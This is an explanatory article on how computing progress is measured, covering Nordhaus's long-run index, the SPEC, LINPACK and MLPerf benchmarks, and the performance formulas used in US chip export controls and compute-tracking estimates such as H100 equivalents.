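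Nordhaus links these measures to the early ones through the VAX-11/780, the reference machine for MIPS ratings. On his scale, the VAX has about 150 million times the power of manual calculation, so a computer that runs a set of test programs ten times as fast scores 1.5 billion. This assumes that modern benchmarks differ only by a constant factor, which Nordhaus says is roughly true.

### A two-trillion-fold gain

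By 2006 computing power had reached about 2.05 trillion times that of manual calculation. The cost of a computation had fallen by a factor of 7.1 trillion after inflation. Measured in hours of labour, it had fallen by a factor of 73 trillion, a larger drop because wages rose faster than prices. The table compares the median computing power and cycle speed of the machines of each period. For an electronic computer, cycle speed is the rate of its internal clock.

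| Period | Computing power (manual = 1) | Cycles per second |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | 0.1 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 0.2 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 0.75 |
| 1940s | 1,670 | 25,000 |
| 1950s | 118,000 | 180,000 |
| 1960s | 2.9 million | 1 million |
| 1970s | 75 million | 5.6 million |
| 1980s | 150 million | 8 million |
| 1990s | 40 billion | 182 million |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | 1.8 billion |

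Before the war, progress was around 3% a year, about the same as productivity growth in the rest of the economy. A statistical test suggests that the trend most likely broke in 1944, though neighbouring years can't be ruled out. After 1945, performance per dollar improved by an average of 45% a year. (Nordhaus uses continuous rates, so 69% a year means doubling every year.) The rate varied from 22% between 1975 and 1985 to 74% in the following decade, and Nordhaus could not explain the slower period.

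The size of the break depends on the weak early data. In Nordhaus's index, the best machines before World War II were between 10 and 100 times as fast as manual calculation. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, put the gain at a thousandfold by 1940. If that gain all came after 1900, growth averaged 17% a year. Growth would still have accelerated in the 1940s, but from a much higher rate.

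Hardware metrics would have understated the later growth. Computing power rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than clock speed between 1938 and 2006. One reason is that newer processors do more in each clock cycle. In Nordhaus's test, the 1.7 GHz computer completed nearly two additions per cycle. Between 1982 and 2001, computing power grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law implies, a thirtyfold difference over the 19 years. Addition time was a better simple substitute for the full index, improving at almost the same rate from 1900 to 1978.

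### Does the chain drift?

Small errors in joining the measures could add up to a large one over a trillionfold change. The test on the 1.7 GHz computer checks for this by comparing the machine directly with manual calculation. The chained index gives 4.1 × 10¹¹ and the direct test gives 4.7 × 10¹¹, a gap of about 15%. Spread over a century and a half, that is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

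This is good evidence that the links hold for arithmetic, but the test only involved adding and multiplying, so it doesn't show whether the index is right about word processing or simulation. It also wouldn't reveal an error in the manual times of 7 and 80 seconds, because such an error would shift both figures equally.

The index's total can depend heavily on a single link. In an earlier version, *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2002) found that computing power had grown by a factor of only 75 billion by 2002. In that version, the VAX is about 12.5 million times as powerful as manual calculation, compared with 150 million times in the 2007 version. This twelvefold revision accounts for most of the difference between the two totals, and four more years of progress account for much of the rest.

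Growth rates are the more dependable part of the index, because revising a link changes the level of every later machine but not the growth rates between them. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reported that the cost axis of a chart in the 2001 version seemed to be wrong by about seven orders of magnitude. But performance per dollar in that version rose tenfold roughly every five years after 1940, close to the 5.6 years that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found with a largely separate dataset.

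### Two suites, two growth rates

Measured growth rates still depend on which programs are used. Nordhaus and his assistant Eric Weese compared two benchmark suites for personal computers, SYSmark98 and WorldBench, on the same 30 machines from December 1998 to November 1999. The logarithms of the scores had a correlation of 0.96, so the suites ranked the machines in much the same order. But performance per dollar improved by 38% a year on SYSmark98 and by 24% on WorldBench. Compounded continuously over ten years, those rates would produce gains of 45-fold and 11-fold.

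Two suites can be highly correlated and still show different growth rates. If every logarithmic score on one suite were exactly 1.5 times the logarithmic score on the other, the correlation would be perfect and the growth rate would be 1.5 times as high. The disagreement appeared even in results for the same program, Excel 97, and the publishers of the suites could not explain it. But eleven months is too short to measure a trend well. Both rates have standard errors of about 20 percentage points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

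A longer comparison, from 1992 to 2002, is more informative. Performance per dollar rose by 52% a year on WorldBench and by 62% a year in Nordhaus's index, with standard errors of only 2 or 3 percentage points. The two samples contained different machines, which may explain some of the gap. WorldBench consists of ordinary office and home software, so the index may overstate how much faster computers became for people who mostly used such programs.

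### Why official price indexes fell more slowly

American agencies have mostly used the hedonic method for their official computer price indexes, which means they regress prices on features such as memory, disk size and clock speed. The coefficients estimate the price of each feature, and the agencies use these estimates to adjust for changes in quality. The table compares three official indexes with Nordhaus's own and two academic ones, one by Ernst Berndt and Neal Rappaport and the other by Paul Chwelos.

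| Index | Years | Based on | Fall in real price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, computers and peripherals | 1990–2004 | Components | 17.8% |
| Official, personal computers | 1990–2004 | Components | 28.6% |
| Official, semiconductors | 1990–2004 | Components | 50.5% |
| Berndt and Rappaport, personal computers | 1989–1999 | Components | 38.3% |
| Chwelos, desktop computers | 1990–1998 | Performance | 37.2% |
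| Nordhaus, computing power | 1990–2002 | Performance | 57.5% |

Nordhaus gives two reasons for the gap. The first is that component prices may be a poor guide to performance. An official regression designed in 1999 included clock speed, memory, disk size and whether the computer came with speakers, but no test of how fast it ran programs. The price of each feature can also be unstable. In Berndt, Zvi Griliches and Rappaport's study of personal computers, the coefficient on speed changed by a factor of more than ten from one year to another. Their estimates of the yearly fall in prices from 1989 to 1992 ranged from 9.7% to 36.6%, depending on how they set up the regression.

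The second reason, which Nordhaus considers more important, is that people buy computers for more than computation. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, and its Pentium 4 processor cost $218. The other $591 paid for the disks, ports, case, software and assembly, which probably got cheaper more slowly than computation. Suppose the price of computation falls by 57% a year and the price of everything else in the computer by 20%. If computation makes up a quarter of the cost, a correct index for the whole computer falls by about 29% a year (0.25 × 57 + 0.75 × 20).

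The table supports this second explanation. The official index for semiconductors is also component-based, but it fell almost as fast as Nordhaus's. Chwelos measured performance, but as one of several features buyers cared about, and got nearly the same result as Berndt and Rappaport. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from what each index counts as the product, so an official index can accurately track the price of computers and still be a bad measure of the price of computing.

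### Tasks that older machines could not do

Nordhaus argues that his index probably understates progress because the bundle of tasks keeps changing. The index would be almost the same if the bundle had stayed as it was in 1900, when it contained only addition, since computing power and addition speed grew together. A bundle of modern tasks would show a much larger gain than the index does, because it would include tasks that no machine of 1900 could do at any price, such as simulating a car crash. The index misses this gain because a benchmark only includes tasks that are practical for the computers of its time.

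The argument is convincing for the long run, but it leaves the size of the understatement unknown. An ideal index would include a task that is still impossible at its reservation price, the price at which demand for it would fall to zero, and nobody knows what an insurer in 1900 would have paid for a crash simulation. The argument is weaker for recent decades. Nordhaus wrote in 2002 that the disagreement between benchmarks since 1990 made it doubtful whether the same reasoning applied to that period, and the slower growth on WorldBench suggests an overstatement instead.

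Welfare also doesn't rise in proportion to computing power. As computation gets cheaper, people use it for less valuable purposes. Computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so even very rapid improvement in them did little for the early post-war economy.

### Extending the index to 2022

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, continued Nordhaus's approach using newer SPEC results and the prices of processors instead of whole computers. The cost of computation, averaged over four SPEC measures, fell by about 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% from 2005 to 2015 and 3% from 2015 to 2022.

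The average for the last period combines cost measures that moved in opposite directions. SPEC's "speed" scores are based on the time a machine takes to finish one task, and its "rate" scores on how many tasks it finishes in a given time. Chips with many cores do well on rate because they can work on several tasks at once. From 2015 to 2022, the cost of integer arithmetic measured by rate fell by about 11% a year, while the cost of floating-point arithmetic measured by speed rose by about 15%.

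Much computing had also moved to graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations in parallel. Coyle and Hampton wanted to include them but had no data on how much computing people did on each kind of chip. They assumed GPUs had a 1% share in 2006. If that share grew by 10% a year, the cost of computation fell by about 4% a year after 2015, compared with about 17% a year if the share grew by 30%.

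## Standard programs for rating computers: SPEC, LINPACK and MLPerf

For recent computers, Nordhaus's index depends on suites of test programs. Engineers developed such programs because instructions per second had failed as a common unit. The time a computer needs for a program is:

time = number of instructions ÷ instructions per second

A computer with a higher MIPS rating can be slower, because the amount of work in an instruction varies between machines. Suppose a program takes 10 million instructions on one computer and 25 million simpler ones on another. If the first computer performs 5 million instructions per second and the second performs 10 million, the second has twice the MIPS rating but takes 2.5 seconds to run the program instead of 2.

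Better hardware can lower a MIPS rating. A computer without floating-point circuits carries out each floating-point operation as dozens of quick integer instructions. It may perform more instructions per second than a computer with those circuits and still take much longer to finish the same program.

### Whetstone and Dhrystone

In 1976 Harold Curnow and Brian Wichmann published Whetstone, a short program for rating computers on scientific work. It was synthetic, meaning that it imitated the mix of operations in real programs without calculating anything useful. Wichmann had found that mix with the Whetstone compiler, which translated programs into simple instructions for an imaginary machine, by counting how often each kind of instruction occurred. Ratings were in these "Whetstone instructions" per second, so the unit did not depend on the instruction set of the computer under test.

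Reinhold Weicker's Dhrystone program (1984) rated computers on work without floating-point arithmetic, such as procedure calls and text handling. The rating was the number of times per second a computer completed the program's main loop. The VAX-11/780 scored 1,757, and manufacturers divided their own machines' results by that number to advertise a figure in "Dhrystone MIPS".

Both programs were small enough to fit in a processor's fastest memory, so they barely tested the rest of the memory system. Compilers could also inflate their ratings by skipping work that had no effect on the output, and synthetic programs contain a lot of such work. Weicker revised Dhrystone in 1988 to make this harder, but the program still spent much of its time copying and comparing strings of text, so a faster routine for those two tasks could raise the whole rating.

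### How SPEC calculates a score

SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, is a non-profit organisation that dates from 1988. Its CPU suites consist mostly of real applications, such as a chess program, a Python interpreter and a model of ocean currents. Testers compile the source code for their own machine, and SPEC's tools check that the answers are right. Each program gets a ratio:

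ratio = time on the reference machine ÷ time on the tested machine

The current reference machine is a Lenovo server with a processor from 2019. It took 37,556 seconds to run one version of an Othello-playing program, so a computer that takes 2,956 seconds has a ratio of 12.7. The score for a suite of n programs is the geometric mean of their ratios, which is the nth root of their product.

The times in this table, all in seconds, are invented.

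| Program | Old reference | New reference | Computer A | Computer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 800 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Compression | 400 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Weather | 600 | 600 | 300 | 100 |

With the old reference machine, A's ratios are 8, 4 and 2, and its score is the cube root of 64, or 4. B's ratios are 4, 2 and 6, and its score is the cube root of 48, or 3.63. With the new machine, the scores fall to 2 and 1.82, but A still leads by 10%. If the scores were ordinary averages, changing the machine would reverse the ranking. A would lead by 4.67 to 4 with the old machine, and B would lead by 2.67 to 2 with the new one.

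The drawback of the geometric mean is that it doesn't correspond to the time for any actual workload. A and B each need 500 seconds to run all three programs once, so they are equally fast by Smith's standard, which is the time taken to do a specified amount of computation.

SPEC also tries to make every machine do the same amount of work. *SPEC CPU* (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how SPEC's committee prepared the latest suite. One candidate program, which divides shapes into small cells for engineering calculations, could need 30% more or fewer steps depending on the processor and compiler, so the committee switched off the part responsible. For a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints, the committee chose problems with no solution, which forces every machine to search all the possibilities.

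This strictness makes the comparison between computers fair but narrows what the score measures. Faster processors, faster memory and better compilers all raise the score, but a better algorithm does not, because the program is fixed. The haulage firm's new design, which halved the operations needed for each plan, would not have raised a SPEC score.

The committee also removes code written for particular processors, which rules out some important software. It considered llama.cpp and whisper.cpp, which run language and speech-recognition models, but left them out because the portable versions spent 95% of their time in a single inefficient loop and behaved differently from the originals.

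### Retiring and replacing a suite

SPEC (2026) released the current version, SPEC CPU 2026, on 5 May. It has 52 benchmarks, up from 43 in CPU 2017, counting speed and rate versions separately. Suites need replacing partly because computers and software grow. The largest programs in the speed tests now need 64 GB of memory, up from 16 GB. The new suite also has more programs with large amounts of code, which make it hard for a processor to fetch instructions fast enough.

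Only nine of the 38 distinct programs in SPEC's CPU 2026 suite keep a name from CPU 2017, according to *SPEC CPU2026* (2026), a study of how the suite behaves on several processors. Even those nine have new inputs or newer source code. SPEC says that no formula can convert scores from one version to the other, and that comparisons are valid only within a version.

Forecasters who want a long series of scores have to link the versions themselves. They can use systems with scores on both CPU 2017 and CPU 2026, and SPEC's timetable for retiring the old suite makes more of these available. From three months after the announcement, anyone who submitted a CPU 2017 result also had to submit a CPU 2026 result for the same system. SPEC was due to stop accepting CPU 2017 results after six months, in early November 2026.

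In unofficial tests by ServeTheHome, a site that reviews servers, CPU 2026 scores were about half the CPU 2017 scores for both integer and floating-point work. Lower scores are expected because the new reference machine is faster. Doubling the new scores would roughly link the two suites for the machines of 2026, but that is little evidence that the suites would show the same growth over time. Nordhaus's two suites for personal computers gave different growth rates even though they ranked machines almost identically.

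### Three ratings for one supercomputer

The TOP500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers that has appeared since 1993, ranks machines with LINPACK. The test is to solve a dense system of linear equations, in which every equation may involve every unknown. For n equations, the rating is:

LINPACK rating = (⅔n³ + 2n²) ÷ time

The numerator is the number of floating-point operations in the standard method of solution. Testers choose the number of equations, n, to suit their machine. A system of 10 million equations has 10¹⁴ coefficients and takes about 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations to solve, or more than 6 million operations per coefficient. A processor can therefore reuse each number many times after fetching it from memory and spends most of its time calculating.

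Much scientific software instead solves sparse systems of equations, in which each equation contains only a few of the unknowns. In a simulation of heat flow, for example, each point interacts only with its neighbours. HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) solves a sparse system by improving an approximate answer step by step. A processor does only a few operations with each number it fetches, so HPCG mainly tests memory and the connections between processors.

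HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision test, uses dense equations, as LINPACK does, but lets the computer do most of the arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers and then refine the answer. LINPACK's rules require 64-bit precision throughout, which is more than training AI models needs. Many modern chips have special circuits for shorter numbers, and LINPACK can't measure how fast those circuits are.

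The Chinese machine LineShine has led the TOP500 since June 2026. The table takes its LINPACK and HPCG results from the TOP500 lists (2026) and its mixed-precision results from IT-Online's report on the June edition, *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026). All figures are in exaFLOP/s (10¹⁸ FLOP/s).

| Supercomputer | LINPACK | HPCG | Mixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 0.0220 | 7.92 |
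| El Capitan | 1.809 | 0.0174 | 16.7 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 0.0141 | 11.4 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 0.0056 | 11.6 |

LineShine's rating is 360 times as high on the mixed-precision test as on HPCG, and its lead over other computers also depends on the test. It is about 20% faster than El Capitan on LINPACK but less than half as fast in mixed precision, because it has no accelerators, the chips that specialise in such arithmetic. Aurora's LINPACK rating is less than half of LineShine's, but Aurora is almost 50% faster in mixed precision.

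LINPACK is a function-based metric because it times a defined job, but its results are much like those of a hardware-based one. LineShine reaches 80% of its theoretical peak on LINPACK, which solves dense equations, but only 0.8% on HPCG, which solves sparse ones. Peak rates, which chip export rules rely on, therefore predict performance fairly well on dense equations but very poorly on sparse ones.

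The TOP500 also shows that a long-running series can become less representative of its subject even when the test stays the same. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and the combined LINPACK performance of all 500 rose by 4.4% in six months. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* attributes this to AI data centres, which are absorbing most of the new hardware. A forecaster who used the TOP500's total to track the world's computing power would see a slowdown while companies were building at an unprecedented rate.

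### MLPerf: time to a trained model

AI training needed another kind of test because engineers can make a system process data faster with shortcuts that leave the finished model less accurate. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) therefore measured the time a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality. In one of the first tasks, the system had to train an image-recognition network called ResNet-50 until it classified 74.9% of test images correctly.

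This measure also accounts for a drawback of very large systems. To keep many chips busy, engineers train a model on larger batches of examples, but the model may then need more examples in total. ResNet-50 needed about 64 passes through its training data with batches of 4,000 images, and more than 80 with batches of 16,000. A system that used the larger batches to process images twice as fast would train the model at most 1.6 times as fast.

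Training involves chance, so two runs with the same setup can take different times. In the first versions of MLPerf, testers ran each task five or ten times, dropped the fastest and slowest runs and averaged the rest. Unlike SPEC, MLPerf has no overall score. Mattson and colleagues argued that no single weighting of the tasks would suit all users.

None of the seven tasks in the first version, v0.5, remains in v6.1, the November 2026 version. The table shows some of the replacements, based on *Benchmark Suite Results* and later task lists from MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs MLPerf.

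| Job | Models to train, with the last version that included each |
|---|---|
| Language | GNMT and Transformer (v0.7), GPT-3 (v4.1), BERT (v5.0), Llama 3.1 405B (v6.0), DeepSeek-V3 (current) |
| Recommending products | DLRM (v2.1), DLRM-dcnv2 (v6.0), DLRMv4 (current) |
| Detecting objects in images | SSD (v1.1), Mask R-CNN (v3.1), RetinaNet (v5.1) |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion v2 (v5.0), FLUX.1 (current) |
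| Learning by trial and error | MiniGo (v2.1), Qwen3.5 397B (current) |

MLCommons has replaced tasks quickly in recent versions. Four of the seven tasks in v5.1, the November 2025 version, were gone a year later. MLCommons (2025) replaced GPT-3 with Llama 3.1 405B after v4.1 because Llama better represented current language models. A year later, MLCommons (2026) added DeepSeek-V3 because leading developers had moved to "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) for each piece of text. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters.

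MLPerf measures how quickly systems can train a given model, but not how quickly developers can produce a model with a given ability. In its main division, everyone has to train the same model, so a more efficient design, such as mixture-of-experts, can't improve the times on an existing task. It enters the suite as a new task, whose times are not comparable with the old ones. Even a task that keeps its name may change, as when the accuracy target for ResNet-50 rose from 74.9% to 75.9% between v0.5 and v0.6.

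The best times also depend on both the speed of the chips and their number. The fastest entries in v0.6 used on average 5.5 times as many chips as those in v0.5, only six months earlier. Comparing systems with equal numbers of chips removes this effect, but the result still depends on the task. NVIDIA (2026) reports that 1,024 of its new Vera Rubin chips completed the DeepSeek-V3 task in 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 minutes for the same number of previous-generation chips. On the other six tasks, the new chips were 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

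### Tuning to the test

The clearest evidence of tuning comes from 2024, when SPEC found that many CPU 2017 results for Intel processors broke its rules. Intel's compiler had sped up one of the test programs with an optimization that relied on advance knowledge of that program's code and data and would help few other programs.

A larger suite reduces the gain from such tricks. Doubling the speed of one program raises the geometric mean by 7% in a suite of ten programs, but by only 5% in the largest CPU 2026 suite, which has 14. The committee also avoided programs that spend most of their time in a few functions, and gave many programs several inputs, so that an optimisation that suits one input may fail on the others. SPEC publishes "base" scores, for which testers are restricted in how they compile the programs, and "peak" scores, for which they have more freedom.

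Tuning is harder to separate from real progress in MLPerf. Between v0.5 and v0.6, the best results for 16-chip systems improved by a factor of 1.3 on average, even though the hardware did not change and the quality targets were higher. More recently, Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that software changes alone raised performance by about 20% on AMD's chips and by 20–85% on NVIDIA's, depending on the task.

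Mattson and colleagues believed that much of the early improvement reached ordinary users through better general software, though some came from rule changes and better versions of the test programs. They didn't measure how much faster other training jobs became, which is needed to separate the general gains from those specific to the benchmark.

MLPerf requires submitters to publish their code, and results for commercially available systems must use software that its makers support for general use. The rules also limit which training settings submitters may adjust, and during the review submitters may copy a competitor's settings and resubmit. A company that finds better settings by running thousands of trials therefore gains little lasting advantage over one that can't afford to.

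## Operations per second in chip export rules and compute tracking

Officials who regulate computer and chip exports have mostly relied on peak performance, which they can calculate from a specification sheet, rather than on benchmarks such as SPEC, LINPACK and MLPerf, which require running programs on a finished computer. Since 1991 the US Commerce Department has used several formulas based on peak rates, changing them as new designs made the old ones misleading or manufacturers found ways around them.

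### Rating whole computers, 1991–2006

The first of these formulas was composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It started from the peak rate of each processor, which could include logical and integer operations, and adjusted it for word length:

theoretical performance = peak operations per second × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation counted as one operation, and a 16-bit operation counted as half of one. For a computer with several processors, the exporter added up the processors' ratings, reducing each rating after the first.

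When the department proposed this measure, the computer designer Gordon Bell objected in *If you like pointless exercises* that no machine could ever deliver the rated figure. A device that did quick logical operations on 16-bit data could also get the same rating as one that did 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Bell, then chief scientist at a computer manufacturer, wanted officials to use test programs such as LINPACK or the SPEC suite.

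The government soon had to raise the limits as faster computers came to market. In August 2000 it set the limit for countries such as China and Russia at 28,000 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (2000) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. This was slightly above the 26,000 MTOPS of the eight-processor computers that the government expected to be widely available within months. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the president announced in January 2002 that the limit would rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, almost seven times the limit set 17 months earlier.

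By then buyers could also get around the limit by linking cheap computers into clusters. GAO found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence. The clusters could do less than that figure suggests, because adding up the machines' ratings leaves out the time they spend distributing tasks and exchanging results. Commercial clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading parallel supercomputers. The ratings were also unreliable for single systems. Experts who met in December 1997 found that delivered performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, and recommended reviewing any such measure every two years.

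The formula stayed in use until April 2006. By that time it overrated computers made of ordinary processors relative to vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). The Bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs the export controls. Calculating a rating sometimes required confidential details of a design, and experts could still disagree about the answer. The Bureau replaced it with adjusted peak performance:

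APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit floating-point additions and multiplications, in trillions per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The weights roughly correct for delivered performance, because vector computers came closer to their peak rates on the programs that mattered to officials.

The formula did not add together processors linked by common networks, so the same processors could have ratings a thousandfold apart, as the guide's examples show. An AMD Opteron processor running at 2.6 GHz completes two operations per cycle, or 0.0052 trillion per second, so its rating is 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 of these processors is rated 6.39 because Cray joined them with its own specialised network. If a buyer instead uses ordinary Ethernet to link 1,024 groups of four, the whole cluster gets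 the rating of one group, 0.00624.

### Rating AI chips

Adjusted peak performance was still in use for whole computers in 2023, but it is a poor measure for AI. Developers train most models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and the formula gives a rating of zero to a processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic. In October 2022 the Bureau added limits for individual chips. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met both of these conditions:

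- its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations, was at least 4,800
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

The rule included a condition on data exchange because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. The condition was easy to avoid. Nvidia's A100 chip exceeded 4,800 and had links of exactly 600 GB/s, so Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, with the same peak rate but 400 GB/s links. It did the same with the newer H100, which has 900 GB/s links, and sold the result as the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, the model that MLPerf now uses, on H800s.

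A year later the Bureau concluded that some chips outside its limits were nearly as good for training AI models as those inside. It dropped the condition on links between chips, as the National Law Review reported, and kept the limit of 4,800. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it also replaced the old calculation, which companies had interpreted in different ways, with total processing performance (TPP):

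TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The TPP formula doubles MacTOPS because specification sheets count each step as two operations. A chip with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one with 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them. Manufacturers must ignore the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data.

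A limit on each chip's TPP alone would allow a buyer to replace one large chip with several small ones. The Bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors. The strictest controls applied to data-centre chips with:

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

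If a manufacturer divides a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 mm² into three equal parts, each part has a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 6, so the controls still apply. Dividing it into four would avoid the controls because each part would have a TPP of only 1,200, but the buyer would have to connect more chips. A weaker set of controls covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

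### The A100, H100 and H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. The table compares it with the 80 GB A100 and H100 data-centre modules that have the highest memory bandwidth, using Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Peak at 16 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
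| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |

The TPP of the H20 is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400, and its density is just under 3.2. The density is low because the H20 is as large as the H100 but does much less arithmetic. The formula leaves out the speed of links to other chips and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from memory, and Nvidia reduced neither. The H20 has the H100's full 900 GB/s links, which the H800 lacked, and more memory bandwidth than the H100.

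Memory bandwidth matters most when a trained model is generating text. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 70 GB. To generate one token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read all the parameters and do about two operations with each. The H100 can read 70 GB about 48 times a second, and the H20 about 57 times, so the H20 generates text about 19% faster for a single user, even though its TPP is less than a sixth as high. At 48 tokens per second, the H100 performs 6.7 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its 8-bit peak.

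The comparison changes when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. In this simplified example, the H20 is faster for up to about 44 simultaneous users. With 300 users, arithmetic is the bottleneck on both chips, and the H100 is 6.7 times as fast. Training also involves a lot of arithmetic for each number the chip reads, so TPP is a better guide to training than to writing text. Similarly, LINPACK does much more arithmetic than HPCG for each number read.

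Nvidia also adapted a gaming graphics card to the rules. The 2023 controls exempted chips that were not for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

### Adding memory bandwidth to the rules

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a special licence to sell the H20 to China, which halted sales, according to Caixin Global's *US Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026). Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its links to other chips or a combination of the two. GAO's report from 2000 mentions that a Defense Department official was already considering controls based on the bandwidth between processor and memory.

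A rule of January 2026 put a number on memory bandwidth while loosening the policy on sales. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau agreed to consider applications to export chips to China case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse, if a chip has both:

- a TPP below 21,000
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

DRAM is memory held in chips separate from the processor. Two existing products fall within the limits. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives Nvidia's H200 a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and AMD's MI325X a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The Bureau restricted the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so manufacturers can't design a new chip just below the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20.

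*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times more powerful than the H20. That is about right for TPP, where the ratio is 6.7, but the H200's memory bandwidth is only 1.2 times as high. How much the new policy helps Chinese companies therefore depends on whether they use the chips mainly to train models or to run them.

The limit on DRAM bandwidth also has a gap. Groq's LPU, a chip for running trained models, keeps its data in memory on the processor and reads it at 150,000 GB/s, about 45 times the H100's rate. Because this isn't DRAM bandwidth, only the TPP limit would constrain such a chip, and TPP is a poor measure of how fast it generates text. However, on-chip memory takes up a lot of space, and if each chip held half a gigabyte, a 70 GB model would need 140 chips.

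### Counting the world's chips in H100 equivalents

Forecasters face a related problem when they estimate how much computing power the AI industry has. They often convert all chips into H100 equivalents:

H100 equivalents = number of chips × (peak rate of the chip ÷ peak rate of the H100)

They then add up the results for every type of chip to get a single total that they can follow over time, but the total depends on which peak rate they use. The table shows how many H100s one chip of each type is worth by TPP and by memory bandwidth.

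| Chip | By TPP | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| MI325X | 1.31 | 1.79 |

A million H20s would add 150,000 H100 equivalents to the total if measured by TPP and 1.19 million if measured by memory bandwidth. The TPP figure is closer to their value for training large models. For running models, the right figure is between the two and depends on how many users each chip serves at once.

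Number formats create another ambiguity. The H100 can do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, at twice its 16-bit rate, but the A100 can't. An A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100 if both use 16 bits, and 0.16 if each uses its fastest floating-point format. The lower figure is fair only for work that tolerates 8-bit numbers. TPP removes some of this ambiguity by multiplying the rate by the bit length, so doing twice as many operations at half the length doesn't raise a chip's TPP. But that treats an 8-bit operation as half as valuable as a 16-bit one, and a developer whose model works equally well with 8 bits would value them the same.

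The count also assumes that all chips achieve the same share of their peak rate. For training, engineers measure this share as model FLOP utilisation:

utilisation = operations the model needs per second of training ÷ peak operations per second

Well-tuned training runs typically reach 35–50% utilisation, and poorly tuned ones can be as low as 10–20%. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B. Improving utilisation from 40% to 50% has the same effect as buying 25% more chips, but it doesn't change the number of H100 equivalents. If average utilisation stayed the same, it would affect the level of total compute but not its growth rate. Forecasts go wrong when utilisation changes or differs between the companies or countries being compared.

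Utilisation can change with how a company arranges its chips. For example, a company can use one group of chips to read users' prompts and another to write the answers. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic because the model processes many tokens at once, while writing the answer mostly takes memory bandwidth. Nvidia planned its Rubin CPX chip for the reading stage, so that other chips with faster memory could do the writing. A data centre arranged this way can serve more users with the same total peak rate.

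Networking matters most for large training runs. A million H100 equivalents in one well-connected data centre can train a single large model, but the same number spread across thousands of owners can't easily do so, even though it adds just as much to the world total.

### Tracking each architecture separately

Some researchers proposed in 2026 that forecasters replace the single trend line for all AI chips with a separate model of progress for each architecture, or basic type of design. Forecasters would record each architecture's current bottlenecks in the design of the chip, in the processes for designing and manufacturing it, and in its deployment, which includes software and networking. They would then estimate the effect of removing each bottleneck.

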